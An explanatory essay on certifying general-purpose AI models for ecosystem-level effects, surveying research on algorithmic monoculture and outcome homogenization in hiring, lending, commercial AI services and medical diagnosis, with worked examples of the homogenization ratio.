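# Certifying general-purpose AI models for effects that emerge only across their deployments

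## What does it mean for an effect to appear only across deployments?

A general-purpose AI model can perform many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known examples. Developers, outside auditors and public authorities all test such models, and a certificate, in the broad sense, is a formal finding by any of them that a model meets a stated standard. Most of these tests cover one model or one product at a time. But some effects depend on how many organisations use a model at once and which people they use it on. These effects are ecosystem-level, meaning they concern all the systems that act on the same people or market, taken together.

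Hiring is the usual example. Suppose five employers in one city buy software to screen job applications, each from a different vendor, but all five products run on the same general-purpose model. A well-qualified bookkeeper with an unusual career history applies to all five employers. The model associates that history with unreliability, so every product scores her below the cut-off and no recruiter opens her application. Each employer has made one common mistake without knowing about the other four, and nobody has records showing that all five rejected her.

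The bookkeeper is invented, but real job applicants have been in a similar situation. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses four years of data from pymetrics, a vendor whose models screened applicants for 156 employers by scoring how they played a set of online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce. Pymetrics built its own models rather than using a general-purpose one, so the data cannot show how often the bookkeeper's exact situation arises.

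### From the model to the applicant

The provider of a general-purpose model is the company that develops it and places it on the market. A downstream provider, such as each of the five vendors, builds the model into a product. It may write instructions for the model, train it further on the company's own examples (fine-tuning) or add rules and cut-offs around it. The employers are deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their work. The applicant is at the end of the chain, usually has no contract with any company further up, and may not know that a model was used. One company can hold several of these roles, as when a large employer builds its own screening tool directly on a provider's model.

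Each party in this chain has only part of the information. The provider knows its model but may know little about the products that contain it. A vendor knows its own customers but not its rivals'. An employer cannot see where else its applicants have applied. The bookkeeper knows about all five rejections but cannot find out that they share a cause.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report from Stanford University, described much of this early on. It introduced the term "foundation model" for what European law calls a general-purpose model. It treats the decision to deploy a model as separate from the decision to build it, and says people can reason more easily about a specific system with specific users than about a model that might end up in many unforeseen products. It also notes that firms that found a fault in their adapted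 version had no automatic way to report it to the model's developer.

### Repeated flaws, closed exits and small biases

"The model is used everywhere" can describe quite different problems, and they call for different tests.

A flaw may simply repeat across deployments. If a model misreads dates written in the European order, it will misread them in every product that uses it. The total damage may be large, but each instance occurs entirely within one deployment, and anyone who tests the model on European dates will find the fault. The Stanford report compares this kind of flaw to a defective part used in many makes of car. Wide use makes missing the flaw more harmful, but doesn't make it harder to detect.

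The bookkeeper's harm is different because it lies in having nowhere else to go. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) illustrates this with voice assistants. A person whose speech one assistant cannot recognise can buy another, but if every assistant on the market runs on the same algorithm, that person has no speech recognition at all. Similarly, suppose that each of the five screening tools wrongly turns away ten of every hundred qualified applicants. If each tool errs on a different ten, everyone gets past at least one screen, but if all five err on the same ten, those ten people get past none. Each tool's error rate is the same either way, so testing the tools separately cannot show which situation holds. Employers could therefore reduce this harm by using tools with different faults, even if no model improved.

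A bias can also be too small to matter until very large numbers of people are exposed to it. Suppose a model marks down some applicants so slightly that it changes one decision in a thousand. The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, so an employer filling it would see two or three altered decisions and could not distinguish them from noise. Across all 4.2 million applications in the dataset, the same bias would alter about 4,200 decisions. This would be a problem even if no applicant were rejected everywhere. A large enough test of the model alone could detect the bias but not how many people it affects, and that number is the main reason the bias is serious. The Stanford report raises a similar concern about culture, that one implicit perspective, often a socially dominant one, could spread through many areas of life at once.

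### Where the idea came from

The worry about shared weaknesses began with crops. In 1970 a fungus destroyed more than 15% of the US maize harvest because the maize farmers had planted shared an inherited susceptibility to it. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft Windows created the same problem, because a worm that could enter one computer could enter nearly all of them, and spare computers with the same weakness offered no protection.

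Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied the idea to decisions about people. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many separate decision-makers using the same algorithm, and they proved that it can do harm even without anything like the fungus or the worm. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a shared algorithm that is more accurate.

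The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm then leaves stronger candidates behind. Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm gains by adopting, whatever the other does. But if both firms adopt it, the two people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own recruiters. This happens because a second firm using the same ranking adds no new information, whereas a second, independent ranking can correct some of the first one's errors. Either firm could test the shared ranking against its own recruiters and correctly conclude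 that the ranking was more accurate, but the loss appears only when both firms use it.

The Stanford report followed later in 2021 and explained why this might become a general condition. With machine learning, developers had come to share learning methods, then neural network designs with deep learning, and finally the model itself with foundation models. Almost all the leading language systems of the time were adaptations of a handful of models, so an improvement in one could benefit every product built on it, and a defect could spread just as widely. The report described this risk but did not measure it. It said that this homogenization was not inevitable and called for research into whether models trained on similar data fail in the same ways.

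Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, supplied the vocabulary for such research. They widened the term "algorithmic monoculture" to cover different systems that share components, such as training data or an underlying model. The bookkeeper's case fits only this wider sense, because her five employers use five different products. They also introduced "outcome homogenization", which occurs when the same people receive the same outcomes, especially bad ones, from different decision-makers. Systemic failure is the extreme case, in which every system that a person faces gets that person wrong. (The "systemic risk" of the EU's AI Act is a separate legal concept, tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models.) The paper's measure, the homogenization ratio, compares the observed rate of systemic failure with the rate expected if the systems erred independently.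 *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) lists two other names for much the same worry, "systemic exclusion" and "algorithmic blackballing".

Monoculture concerns what decision-makers use, while outcome homogenization concerns what happens to people, and either can occur without the other. Recruiters with the same prejudices can reject the same person everywhere without using any software, and vendors may adapt one model so differently that their products often give different results. The 2022 experiments give this distinction some support. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results that depended on how the model was adapted. A common model therefore makes the bookkeeper's five rejections possible, but finding out how likely they are requires measurement.

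### When an arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

Employers have always rejected good people for poor reasons, so why should it matter more when they all reject the same ones? The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman gave the most influential answer in 2022.

They begin by conceding that there is no general right to a non-arbitrary decision. An employer who interviews only people in purple shoelaces is acting arbitrarily, in the sense that the rule does not serve the employer's own aims. In their view, this is foolish but does not wrong the applicants, because the employer does not owe them a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently. Racial discrimination is an exception because it wrongs people whether or not it is efficient, and an employer who has announced its criteria may also have to keep to them.

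Machine-learning systems pick up accidental patterns in their training data. If the few graduates of some college in that data happened to be bad employees, a system may mark down every later applicant from the same college. This is a nuisance to those graduates if one employer uses the system, but they lose access to a whole sector if most of its employers use it, or use other firms' systems trained on the same data. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale does serious harm according to many moral theories, whether they stress freedom, capabilities or equal standing, and that such harm requires a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even a rule that serves employers' aims may not have a good enough one.

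The wrong therefore lies in the system-wide exclusion, and the arbitrariness matters mainly because it removes a possible excuse. The excluded people need not belong to any group that discrimination law protects, so a system can pass every standard test of group fairness and still exclude the same individuals everywhere. As a remedy besides greater accuracy, Creel and Hellman propose that employers choose at random, for each decision, among several models that perform about equally well, so that one model's mistakes don't lead every employer to reject the same person.

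Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the claim that shared algorithms lead to exclusion. Suppose all firms rank candidates with one algorithm and each in turn hires the best person still available. The runner-up at one firm is first in line at the next, so rejection by one does not mean rejection by all. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether the firms share one algorithm or use ninety. The choice of algorithms affects who those ten are, but Hedden and Raghavan see no clear reason to expect monoculture to harm disadvantaged groups more than others. They also doubt that passing a first screen is worth much to someone who does not get the job. They report that Creel has more recently argued that people screened out by a shared system could reasonably object to it if an easy alternative, such as randomisation, would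 reduce the exclusion.

The reply is convincing when firms are determined to fill a fixed number of jobs, but less so elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hires anyone above a fixed score, using a variety of algorithms will get more people hired, though they point out that this assumes more jobs. The equivalent assumption is often reasonable in lending, since a bank can usually make one more sound loan. And when a voice assistant recognizes one person's speech, it takes nothing away from anyone else. In such areas, a shared error can increase the number of people excluded as well as change who they are.

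### What it means to certify a model

What a certificate is worth depends on who made the finding, against what standard, and for how long the finding holds.

In a self-assessment, the provider tests its own product and declares the result. It has full access to the product and an interest in a good result. Pymetrics' researchers, for example, published an analysis of selection rates that found no difference between demographic groups large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. In a third-party audit, an outside body assesses the product, although it often depends on the company for access and sometimes for money. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that the company had constrained them during training to avoid such differences. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent bias audit before employers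 use certain automated hiring tools. Approval by an authority goes further, because a public body examines the evidence and decides whether the product may be sold, as with new medicines.

The choice of standard can matter as much as the choice of examiner. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The pooled selection rate across all of pymetrics' positions was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues applied the same rule to each position separately, they found a statistically significant breach against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. Both results are correct, but neither addresses the bookkeeper's problem, because a vendor could satisfy the rule at every position and still reject the same people for all of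 them.

A finding applies to the version of the model that was tested and the uses the testers had in mind. Providers change their models often, so New York requires an audit from within the past year. A finding about ecosystem-level effects can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. If the bookkeeper had applied a year earlier, when perhaps only one of the five products ran on that model, four other systems would have assessed her separately, even though the model's test results would have been the same in both years.

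## Why do tests of a single model miss what happens when many use it?

The bookkeeper's job prospects could worsen from one year to the next while the model's test results stayed the same. The tests measure how often the model is wrong, but her prospects also depend on whether the other employers' systems are wrong about her.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, record which systems fail which people in a grid they call the failure matrix. Each row is a person and each column is a system. A cell holds a 1 if the system got that person wrong and a 0 otherwise. A test of one model gives the share of 1s in one column, whereas a systemic failure is a row containing only 1s. If five tools each wrongly reject ten of the same hundred applicants, there can be anywhere from zero to ten systemic failures, depending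 on how much their rejections overlap.

The column totals therefore do not determine the rows. Five systems can produce 32 different patterns of right and wrong decisions for each person. Working out how common each pattern is requires 31 frequencies (the last one follows, because they add up to 100%). Testing the five systems separately gives only five numbers, and a larger sample only makes those numbers more precise. They show that the share of people whom every system fails cannot exceed the error rate of the most accurate system, but that share could be almost any value below this limit.

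### Five employers with the same error rate

Suppose 100,000 qualified people apply to the same five employers, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the tools err independently, one tool's mistake about a person doesn't change the chance that the others will reject that person too. The chance that all five do so is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, so all five would reject about 32 of the 100,000 people.

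Now suppose three of the employers use products built on one model, and these products always agree. An applicant then faces three separate judgements instead of five, and the chance of failing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 800 people in 100,000. If all five employers rely on that model, each applicant faces only one judgement, and all five reject the same 20,000 people.

| How the five tools err | Applicants whom no tool rejects | Applicants whom all five reject | Homogenization ratio |
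|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 32,768 | 32 | 1 |
| Three share a model | 51,200 | 800 | 25 |
| All five share a model | 80,000 | 20,000 | 625 |

Each tool's accuracy is the same in all three rows, and so are its group-fairness scores if it wrongly rejects 20% of the women and 20% of the men. The overlap in the tools' errors can also differ between groups without showing up in an audit of any single tool. If the tools erred independently about men but made identical mistakes about women, each would still reject 20% of both. But out of every 100,000 applicants of each sex, all five tools would reject the same 32 men and the same 20,000 women.

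The total number of wrong rejections also stays at 100,000 throughout. Sharing a model concentrates them on fewer people, so the number who suffer none rises too. The total alone therefore gives no reason to object to sharing. The objection depends on the claim, which Toups and colleagues make explicitly, that a first acceptance usually matters far more than a second. That is plausible for jobs, since most people need only one, but less plausible for a freelancer who collects many small contracts of similar value.

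Products that share a model will rarely agree on everyone, so real cases will mostly fall somewhere between the rows of the table. A tester could find out where by running all five tools on the same applicants and recording each person's results. Error rates alone can't measure this overlap because they omit the individual results, and someone testing a single model has only one set of results, with no others to compare.

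### The homogenization ratio

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues turned this comparison into a formula:

homogenization ratio = share of people whom every system fails ÷ (error rate of system 1 × error rate of system 2 × … × error rate of system k)

The formula divides by the number of joint failures expected by chance because inaccurate systems will sometimes all fail the same person even if their errors are independent. A ratio of 1 means joint failures are as common as independence would predict. A higher ratio means the systems tend to fail the same people, and a ratio below 1 means they tend to fail different people. In the example, 32 joint failures are expected by chance, so 32, 800 and 20,000 joint failures give ratios of 1, 25 and 625. A "failure" can be an error or simply a rejection. Counting rejections is useful in hiring, where people often disagree about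 who deserved the job.

For a single system, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the ratio is always 1. Testing one model therefore never produces a warning on this measure, even if the model's mistakes closely match those of other systems.

The ratio can rise even as fewer people are affected. If the model shared by all five employers improved until it wrongly rejected only 5% of qualified applicants, the number rejected everywhere would fall from 20,000 to 5,000, but the ratio would rise from 625 to 160,000. It rises because independent tools with a 5% error rate would almost never all wrongly reject the same person. The ratio should therefore be reported with the number of people affected. Independence is also only one possible null model, and a disputed one, since some applicants may be hard for any system to judge.

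### When employers lose too

Employers, as well as applicants, can lose in ways that a single-model test would miss. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, in a model with two firms, that each firm can gain by adopting a more accurate shared ranking, yet the firms can make worse hires once both have adopted it.

Two firms can each hire using their own recruiters or a shared ranking of candidates. If the ranking is exactly as accurate as each firm's recruiters, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own recruiters, because whoever hires second gains more from a fresh opinion than from the next name on a list the rival has already used. At some higher level of accuracy, the firm does equally well with the ranking or its recruiters. But it would do better with its recruiters if its rival used recruiters too, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore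 be better off if neither used the ranking. If the ranking then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, but both are still worse off than if neither used it.

The model is simple, with one vendor, two firms that value candidates identically, and candidates who accept any offer. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. It holds for three candidates when the errors in their scores follow a bell curve, but Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with fifteen candidates and more frequent large errors in which a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking. The loss disappears if the shared ranking is much more accurate than the recruiters. It can also be small. In one example with two firms, the loss is about 4%, and in another with three, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551.

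Jon Kleinberg's 2021 paper left open how large the loss could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit for any number of firms and rankings. When each firm chooses its ranking in its own interest, the total value of all the firms' hires is on average at least half of what the best choice of available rankings would give.

The argument compares the candidates hired under the best arrangement with those hired under the one the firms settle into. If at least half the value of the best arrangement comes from candidates whom some firm hires earlier under the settled one, the firms already have that half. Otherwise, more than half comes from candidates who are still available when each firm's turn comes. Firms could capture that value by switching rankings, but no firm gains by switching, so they must already be earning at least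 as much.

The guarantee holds only if no candidate has negative value and each ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. A ranking that systematically puts people with unusual careers below weaker candidates breaks the second condition. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as such bias grows, and that there is no guarantee if the bias is unlimited. Even when the guarantee holds, it allows the firms to lose up to half of what the best arrangement would yield, although losses in the known examples are much smaller.

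Firms may also be able to reduce the loss themselves. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) shows that results can improve greatly when firms use a shared algorithm's output strategically instead of just following its recommendations. One reason is that firms waste effort when they all interview the same people. But an employer can plan around its rivals' use of a model only if it knows or suspects that they use it, and the bookkeeper's five employers neither know nor suspect this.

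### What changes when the number of jobs is fixed

The five-employer example assumes that each tool's cut-off stays fixed. With independent tools, 99,968 of the 100,000 applicants would get past at least one screen. The employers might not have jobs for them all, so they would probably raise their cut-offs.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which this happens. Many firms compete for a larger number of applicants, who each prefer some firms to others, and the number of jobs is fixed. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus some random error. Under monoculture, all firms see the same error, while under polyculture, each firm's error is independent. An applicant receives an offer from every firm whose cut-off they pass and accepts the one they like best. The cut-offs settle where every job is filled, so the same number of people end up without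 work under either system.

Monoculture does change who gets hired. Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one firm to score them above the cut-off, so their best score decides whether they get a job. If very large errors are rare, the best of many scores separates strong applicants from weak ones almost perfectly, even if each score alone is unreliable. Nearly all the jobs therefore go to the strongest applicants as the number of firms grows. Under monoculture, every firm uses the same score, so adding firms doesn't correct its errors. Some strong applicants are rejected everywhere while weaker ones are hired.

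Monoculture also has advantages in this model. An applicant who passes the shared cut-off passes it at every firm and can take their favourite job, whereas under polyculture many applicants settle for a firm they like less. Some applicants are more likely to get their first choice under monoculture but less likely to get any job, so which system suits them depends on how much risk they will accept. Extra applications don't help under monoculture because the score is the same everywhere, which Peng and Garg point out may be fairer to people who cannot afford many applications. In US college admissions, students who sent fifteen or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

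Testing the shared score on its own would measure its average error but would not show how the number of firms using it changes who gets hired. Peng and Garg's model treats errors as random, and they say it does not address the spread of racial or socioeconomic bias.

Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture against most objections, but they think the most compelling one may be that a shared system can stop learning. In one of their simulations, people choose repeatedly between two options, always picking the one with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record and the better option has an unlucky start, everyone abandons it and no new evidence can restore its reputation. If people are split into groups with separate records, at least one group is more likely to keep trying it. They proved that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely than separate ones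 to hide the better option. The problem is smaller in hiring, because firms cannot all hire the same favourite and have to try others, but separate assessments still did better than an ordinary shared one in their hiring simulations. An auditor who checked the shared system against past records might find nothing wrong, because there would be few records of the people it had steered firms away from.

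### Would a good enough model solve the problem?

Making a model more accurate lowers the maximum number of systemic failures it can cause, and a model that made no mistakes would cause none. If five employers use the same model to screen 100,000 qualified applicants and its error rate falls from 20% to 5%, 15,000 fewer applicants are rejected by all five. That is a large gain, even though the five employers still wrongly reject the same people.

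Still, the remaining errors all fall on the same people. With independent tools that are wrong 20% of the time, each further application cuts a qualified applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere by 80%. With a shared model, an applicant who is wrongly rejected once is rejected by every employer that uses it. A shared model would have to be wrong about only 0.032% of qualified applicants to match the five independent tools, which leave 32 in 100,000 rejected everywhere.

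Switching to a more accurate tool can even increase systemic failure. Suppose a vendor combines the five independent tools into one product, which rejects an applicant when at least three of the five would. It wrongly rejects about 5.8% of qualified applicants, so it would score well above any of the five on an accuracy test. If all five employers switch to it, the number of qualified people rejected everywhere rises from 32 to 5,792.

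Hedden and Raghavan reach a more favourable conclusion about combined systems, which they call ensembles. In their simulations, a shared ranking that averaged every firm's separate assessment produced slightly better hires than firms using those assessments separately, and it beat an ordinary shared ranking by a wider margin. This is compatible with the example above, which fixes the cut-off and counts rejections, because Hedden and Raghavan fixed the number of jobs and measured the quality of the people hired. An ensemble also requires many independent assessments, which they doubt will often be practical to collect.

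Some evidence suggests that when a service improves, it is less likely to fix the errors that all its competitors also make. Toups and colleagues studied commercial services that recognised speech, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text between 2020 and 2022, with three competing services for each task. Across all cases in which a service became noticeably more accurate from one year to the next, both competitors had also failed on 27% of the items it could have corrected, but on only 10% of the items it did correct. When Amazon's sentiment service improved on one dataset, it corrected 303 items, all of which at least one competitor had already classified correctly.

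This may be partly because items that all three systems get wrong are harder to fix, although Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling the examples they inspected. The systems were also narrow services that predate the current generation of general-purpose models, so the percentages may not apply to those models. The results still show that accuracy can rise while most systemic failures remain, and that a company tracking only its own error rate would not notice.

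### What current benchmarks and audits examine

Developers and auditors test general-purpose models extensively, but nearly always one model or one company at a time. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, surveys these tests. They include capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do, and safety benchmarks, which measure how readily it produces harmful output, usually by sending it a fixed set of prompts and counting the failures. One of the broadest safety benchmarks, AI Luminate, covers twelve hazards, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. Two models with the same failure rate might fail on the same prompts or on entirely different ones.

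Vanschoren organises the study around four dangers from a draft of the EU's Code of Practice: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Testing one model makes sense for these dangers, since a model that helps someone build a weapon is dangerous regardless of which models other people use. Vanschoren notes that the Code puts less emphasis on problems such as bias than most earlier safety research did, and leaves the number of people who use a model to a companion report.

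Tests for overlapping errors may be more likely to appear in evaluations of social impact. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release. It found that developers' own reporting was sparse and that their reporting on bias was declining, while outside researchers covered bias more widely and more rigorously. The study left out effects that depend on deployment, including inequality and effects on the wider ecosystem, because a developer can rarely assess those without knowing how people will use the model. Its findings therefore cannot show how often anyone tests for such effects.

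The criteria for acting on test results have a similar limit. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe that developers mostly decide when to add safeguards by checking whether a model has reached a certain level of capability. They consider this a poor fit for risks that do not show up in a model's performance, such as risks to fundamental rights. Some developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then grow unnoticed, as each model passes by comparison with the last. They list the build-up of risk across the ecosystem among the field's unsolved problems.

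In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a much more demanding kind of audit for the companies that develop the most capable models. Independent auditors would see confidential information, examine the company's security and decision-making as well as its models, and withdraw outdated findings. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies because, they argue, auditors go wrong when they treat one component as the whole system. They also expect auditors who work with several developers to notice patterns that no single developer would see.

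Their proposal does not cover companies that only deploy other developers' models. They chose to audit developers because a fix to a model improves every product built on it, and they say that particular deployments will need separate assessments too. But assessing deployments one at a time would not reveal the overlap either. An auditor who confirmed a 20% error rate at each of the five employers in the example would still have to match applicants across the employers' records to find the 20,000 people whom all five had turned away.

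## Do systems run by different organisations fail the same people?

Systems run by different organisations often fail the same people, and do so more often than would happen by chance. But most of the evidence concerns narrower systems than today's general-purpose models, and in medicine human experts also tend to fail on the same cases. Few researchers can match people across several organisations' records, so most have run the same test cases through several systems and counted the cases that every system got wrong.

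### Shared data and shared models

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues tested their component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that systems sharing more components will fail the same people more often. They started with training data, using datasets common in algorithmic fairness research. German Credit describes 1,000 loan contracts, and another dataset contains US Census survey records on 3.6 million people. For each person in the census data, three models predicted whether the person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance.

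The experiment compared models trained on the same sample of people with models that each had their own sample of the same size, drawn from the same population. Even separate samples resemble each other, so the difference between the two versions is subtle. Still, across three datasets and four types of model, the models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often, although error rates were almost identical in both versions. In parts of the census experiment, however, the separately trained models failed the same people as often or more often, and the gap closed as the samples grew.

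In the census data, the homogenization ratio stayed close to 1 for racial groups but was consistently higher for individuals. The models repeatedly failed particular people without concentrating those failures on any one race.

The results for sharing a foundation model were more mixed. Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, a general image model, to build detectors for earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some detectors kept CLIP unchanged and added a simple classifier on top, others retrained the whole of CLIP, and a third set learned only from the celebrity photographs. The detectors that did not use CLIP overlapped the most, although the hypothesis predicts that they would overlap the least. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that these detectors had learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others from doing so. Among the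 detectors that used CLIP, keeping it unchanged produced more overlap than retraining it, as the hypothesis predicts.

The results were similar for the language model RoBERTa, although the texts came from different sources and allowed only comparisons between groups. Keeping RoBERTa unchanged again produced the most overlap in failures. But retraining only 0.08% of its parameters produced about as much overlap as retraining all of them. Knowing that two vendors started from the same model is therefore not enough to predict how often their products will fail the same person.

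How the models differ also matters. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) compared groups of models with nearly equal accuracy. In one setting, 10% of qualified people were rejected by every model when the models used different parts of the available information, compared with 29% when they differed only in the order in which they had seen the training data. This is a problem for Creel and Hellman's proposal that employers choose at random among equally accurate models, because a random choice helps rejected applicants much less if the models are nearly identical.

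### Commercial services given the same inputs

Toups and colleagues studied commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++, which an existing audit had tested on eleven datasets each year. On every dataset, all three competing services failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent. The table shows five of the eleven datasets. Its third column gives the rate expected if errors were independent, which is the product of the three error rates.

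| Test set | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong if errors were independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Facial emotions (RAF-DB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Chinese-language reviews (Waimai) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

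In many of the datasets, when the most accurate of the three services got an item wrong, both of the others also got it wrong about half the time.

Some inputs are hard, which explains part of the overlap. In one of the emotion datasets, where ten people had labelled each face, the services failed together more often on faces the labellers disagreed about. But they also failed together on some faces all or nearly all the labellers read the same way. To reproduce the results by difficulty alone, Toups and colleagues had to assume that about a quarter of the items were about 3.5 times as error-prone as average. They could not test whether shared data or shared models explained the rest, because the companies disclose little about how they build their services.

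A service that improves can also create new systemic failures. Amazon's sentiment service cut its error rate on the Chinese-language reviews by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021. It stopped misreading 78 reviews that Google and Baidu also misread, but started misreading 78 others that they also misread, so the number of systemic failures did not change. Toups and colleagues state in their introduction that none of Amazon's 303 corrections involved a review that both competitors had misread, but this can be true only of the net change.

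### Two models and two dermatologists

Human experts can also fail the same people, so Toups and colleagues compared two well-known dermatology models with two board-certified dermatologists. All four had judged the same 656 photographs of skin lesions, and biopsies had shown whether each lesion was malignant.

The doctors' errors overlapped more than the models' did. Both doctors were wrong about 155 of the photographs, and exactly one was wrong about another 145. If they had made the same number of errors independently, both would have been wrong about at most 79. At least here, a certificate based on the assumption that human decisions are an independent alternative to a shared model would have been mistaken.

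However, the models' joint failures were spread less evenly across patients. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often on the darkest skin tones than they would if their failures were independent, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The doctors' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. A second opinion from the other model would therefore have helped patients with dark skin less than patients with light skin.

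These findings cover only two doctors and two models, so they are more a reason to check other medical systems than an estimate of how those systems behave. The commercial services, the dermatology models and the models in the 2022 experiments all predate today's general-purpose models. RoBERTa dates from 2019 and CLIP from 2021.

### Real applicants at 156 employers

The pymetrics study is the strongest evidence about real deployers. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played its games from how other people did. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications scored below that, and employers were unlikely to consider them further.

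In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and colleagues could track applicants across employers because pymetrics gave each person a unique identifier. Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected by all four. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied, but a calculation using the rates at the positions people actually chose also found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. The 4% figure for people with ten applications is based on only 522 people, about 21 of whom were rejected everywhere.

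Some of these people were scored twice by the same model. Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one employer, so an applicant could receive an identical score from two companies, though few did. A more general cause was that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly was judged on that result by every pymetrics employer they applied to in that period, even if each employer had its own model. The shared input may therefore matter as much as any similarity between the models, and it would be easier to change.

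To find out whether the same people would have been rejected everywhere without a common vendor, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Rejection from every company was about as common as it would have been if the companies' decisions were independent. Among applicants with four applications, for example, the expected rate was 33.3% and the actual rate was 28.9%. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralised assessment.

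The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing apart from traits such as race, gender and age. Even employers with identical tastes would have found little to agree on. Real applicants differ much more, and some would be rejected more often than others even by assessors who had nothing in common. The pymetrics data contain no outside measure of ability with which to separate this effect from the vendor's.

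Bommasani and colleagues also asked what would have happened if people had applied more widely. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and produced results for 939 people, each of whom received at least 52 recommendations. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the simulation included only positions that shared applicants with those the person had actually applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

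Pymetrics only made recommendations, so the study's records do not show who was eventually hired and cannot be used to answer Hedden and Raghavan's objection about fixed numbers of jobs. The records also come from a single vendor, so they do not show whether applicants did better with employers who bought from its competitors.

Lending researchers have a similar problem. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) draws on 125,345 loan applications to a platform that approves and prices loans without human involvement. The evidence is detailed and concerns real decisions, but it covers only one platform, so researchers can't tell from it whether rejected applicants found a loan elsewhere. No study seems to follow the same public benefits claimants through several systems.

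### Products built on current models

*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), the most direct test of recent products, gave 32 real patient cases, most with X-rays or other scans, to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and a panel of nineteen doctors reviewed the grades. The best products passed only 8 of the 32 cases, and there were 11 cases that all seven products failed.

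If the seven products had failed independently, multiplying their failure rates would give about 6 expected joint failures. They failed together nearly twice as often as that. They also tended to make the same mistake. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, and six of the seven chose the same operation for a patient who did not need surgery. Someone who got wrong advice from one product and asked another for a second opinion would often have received the same wrong advice.

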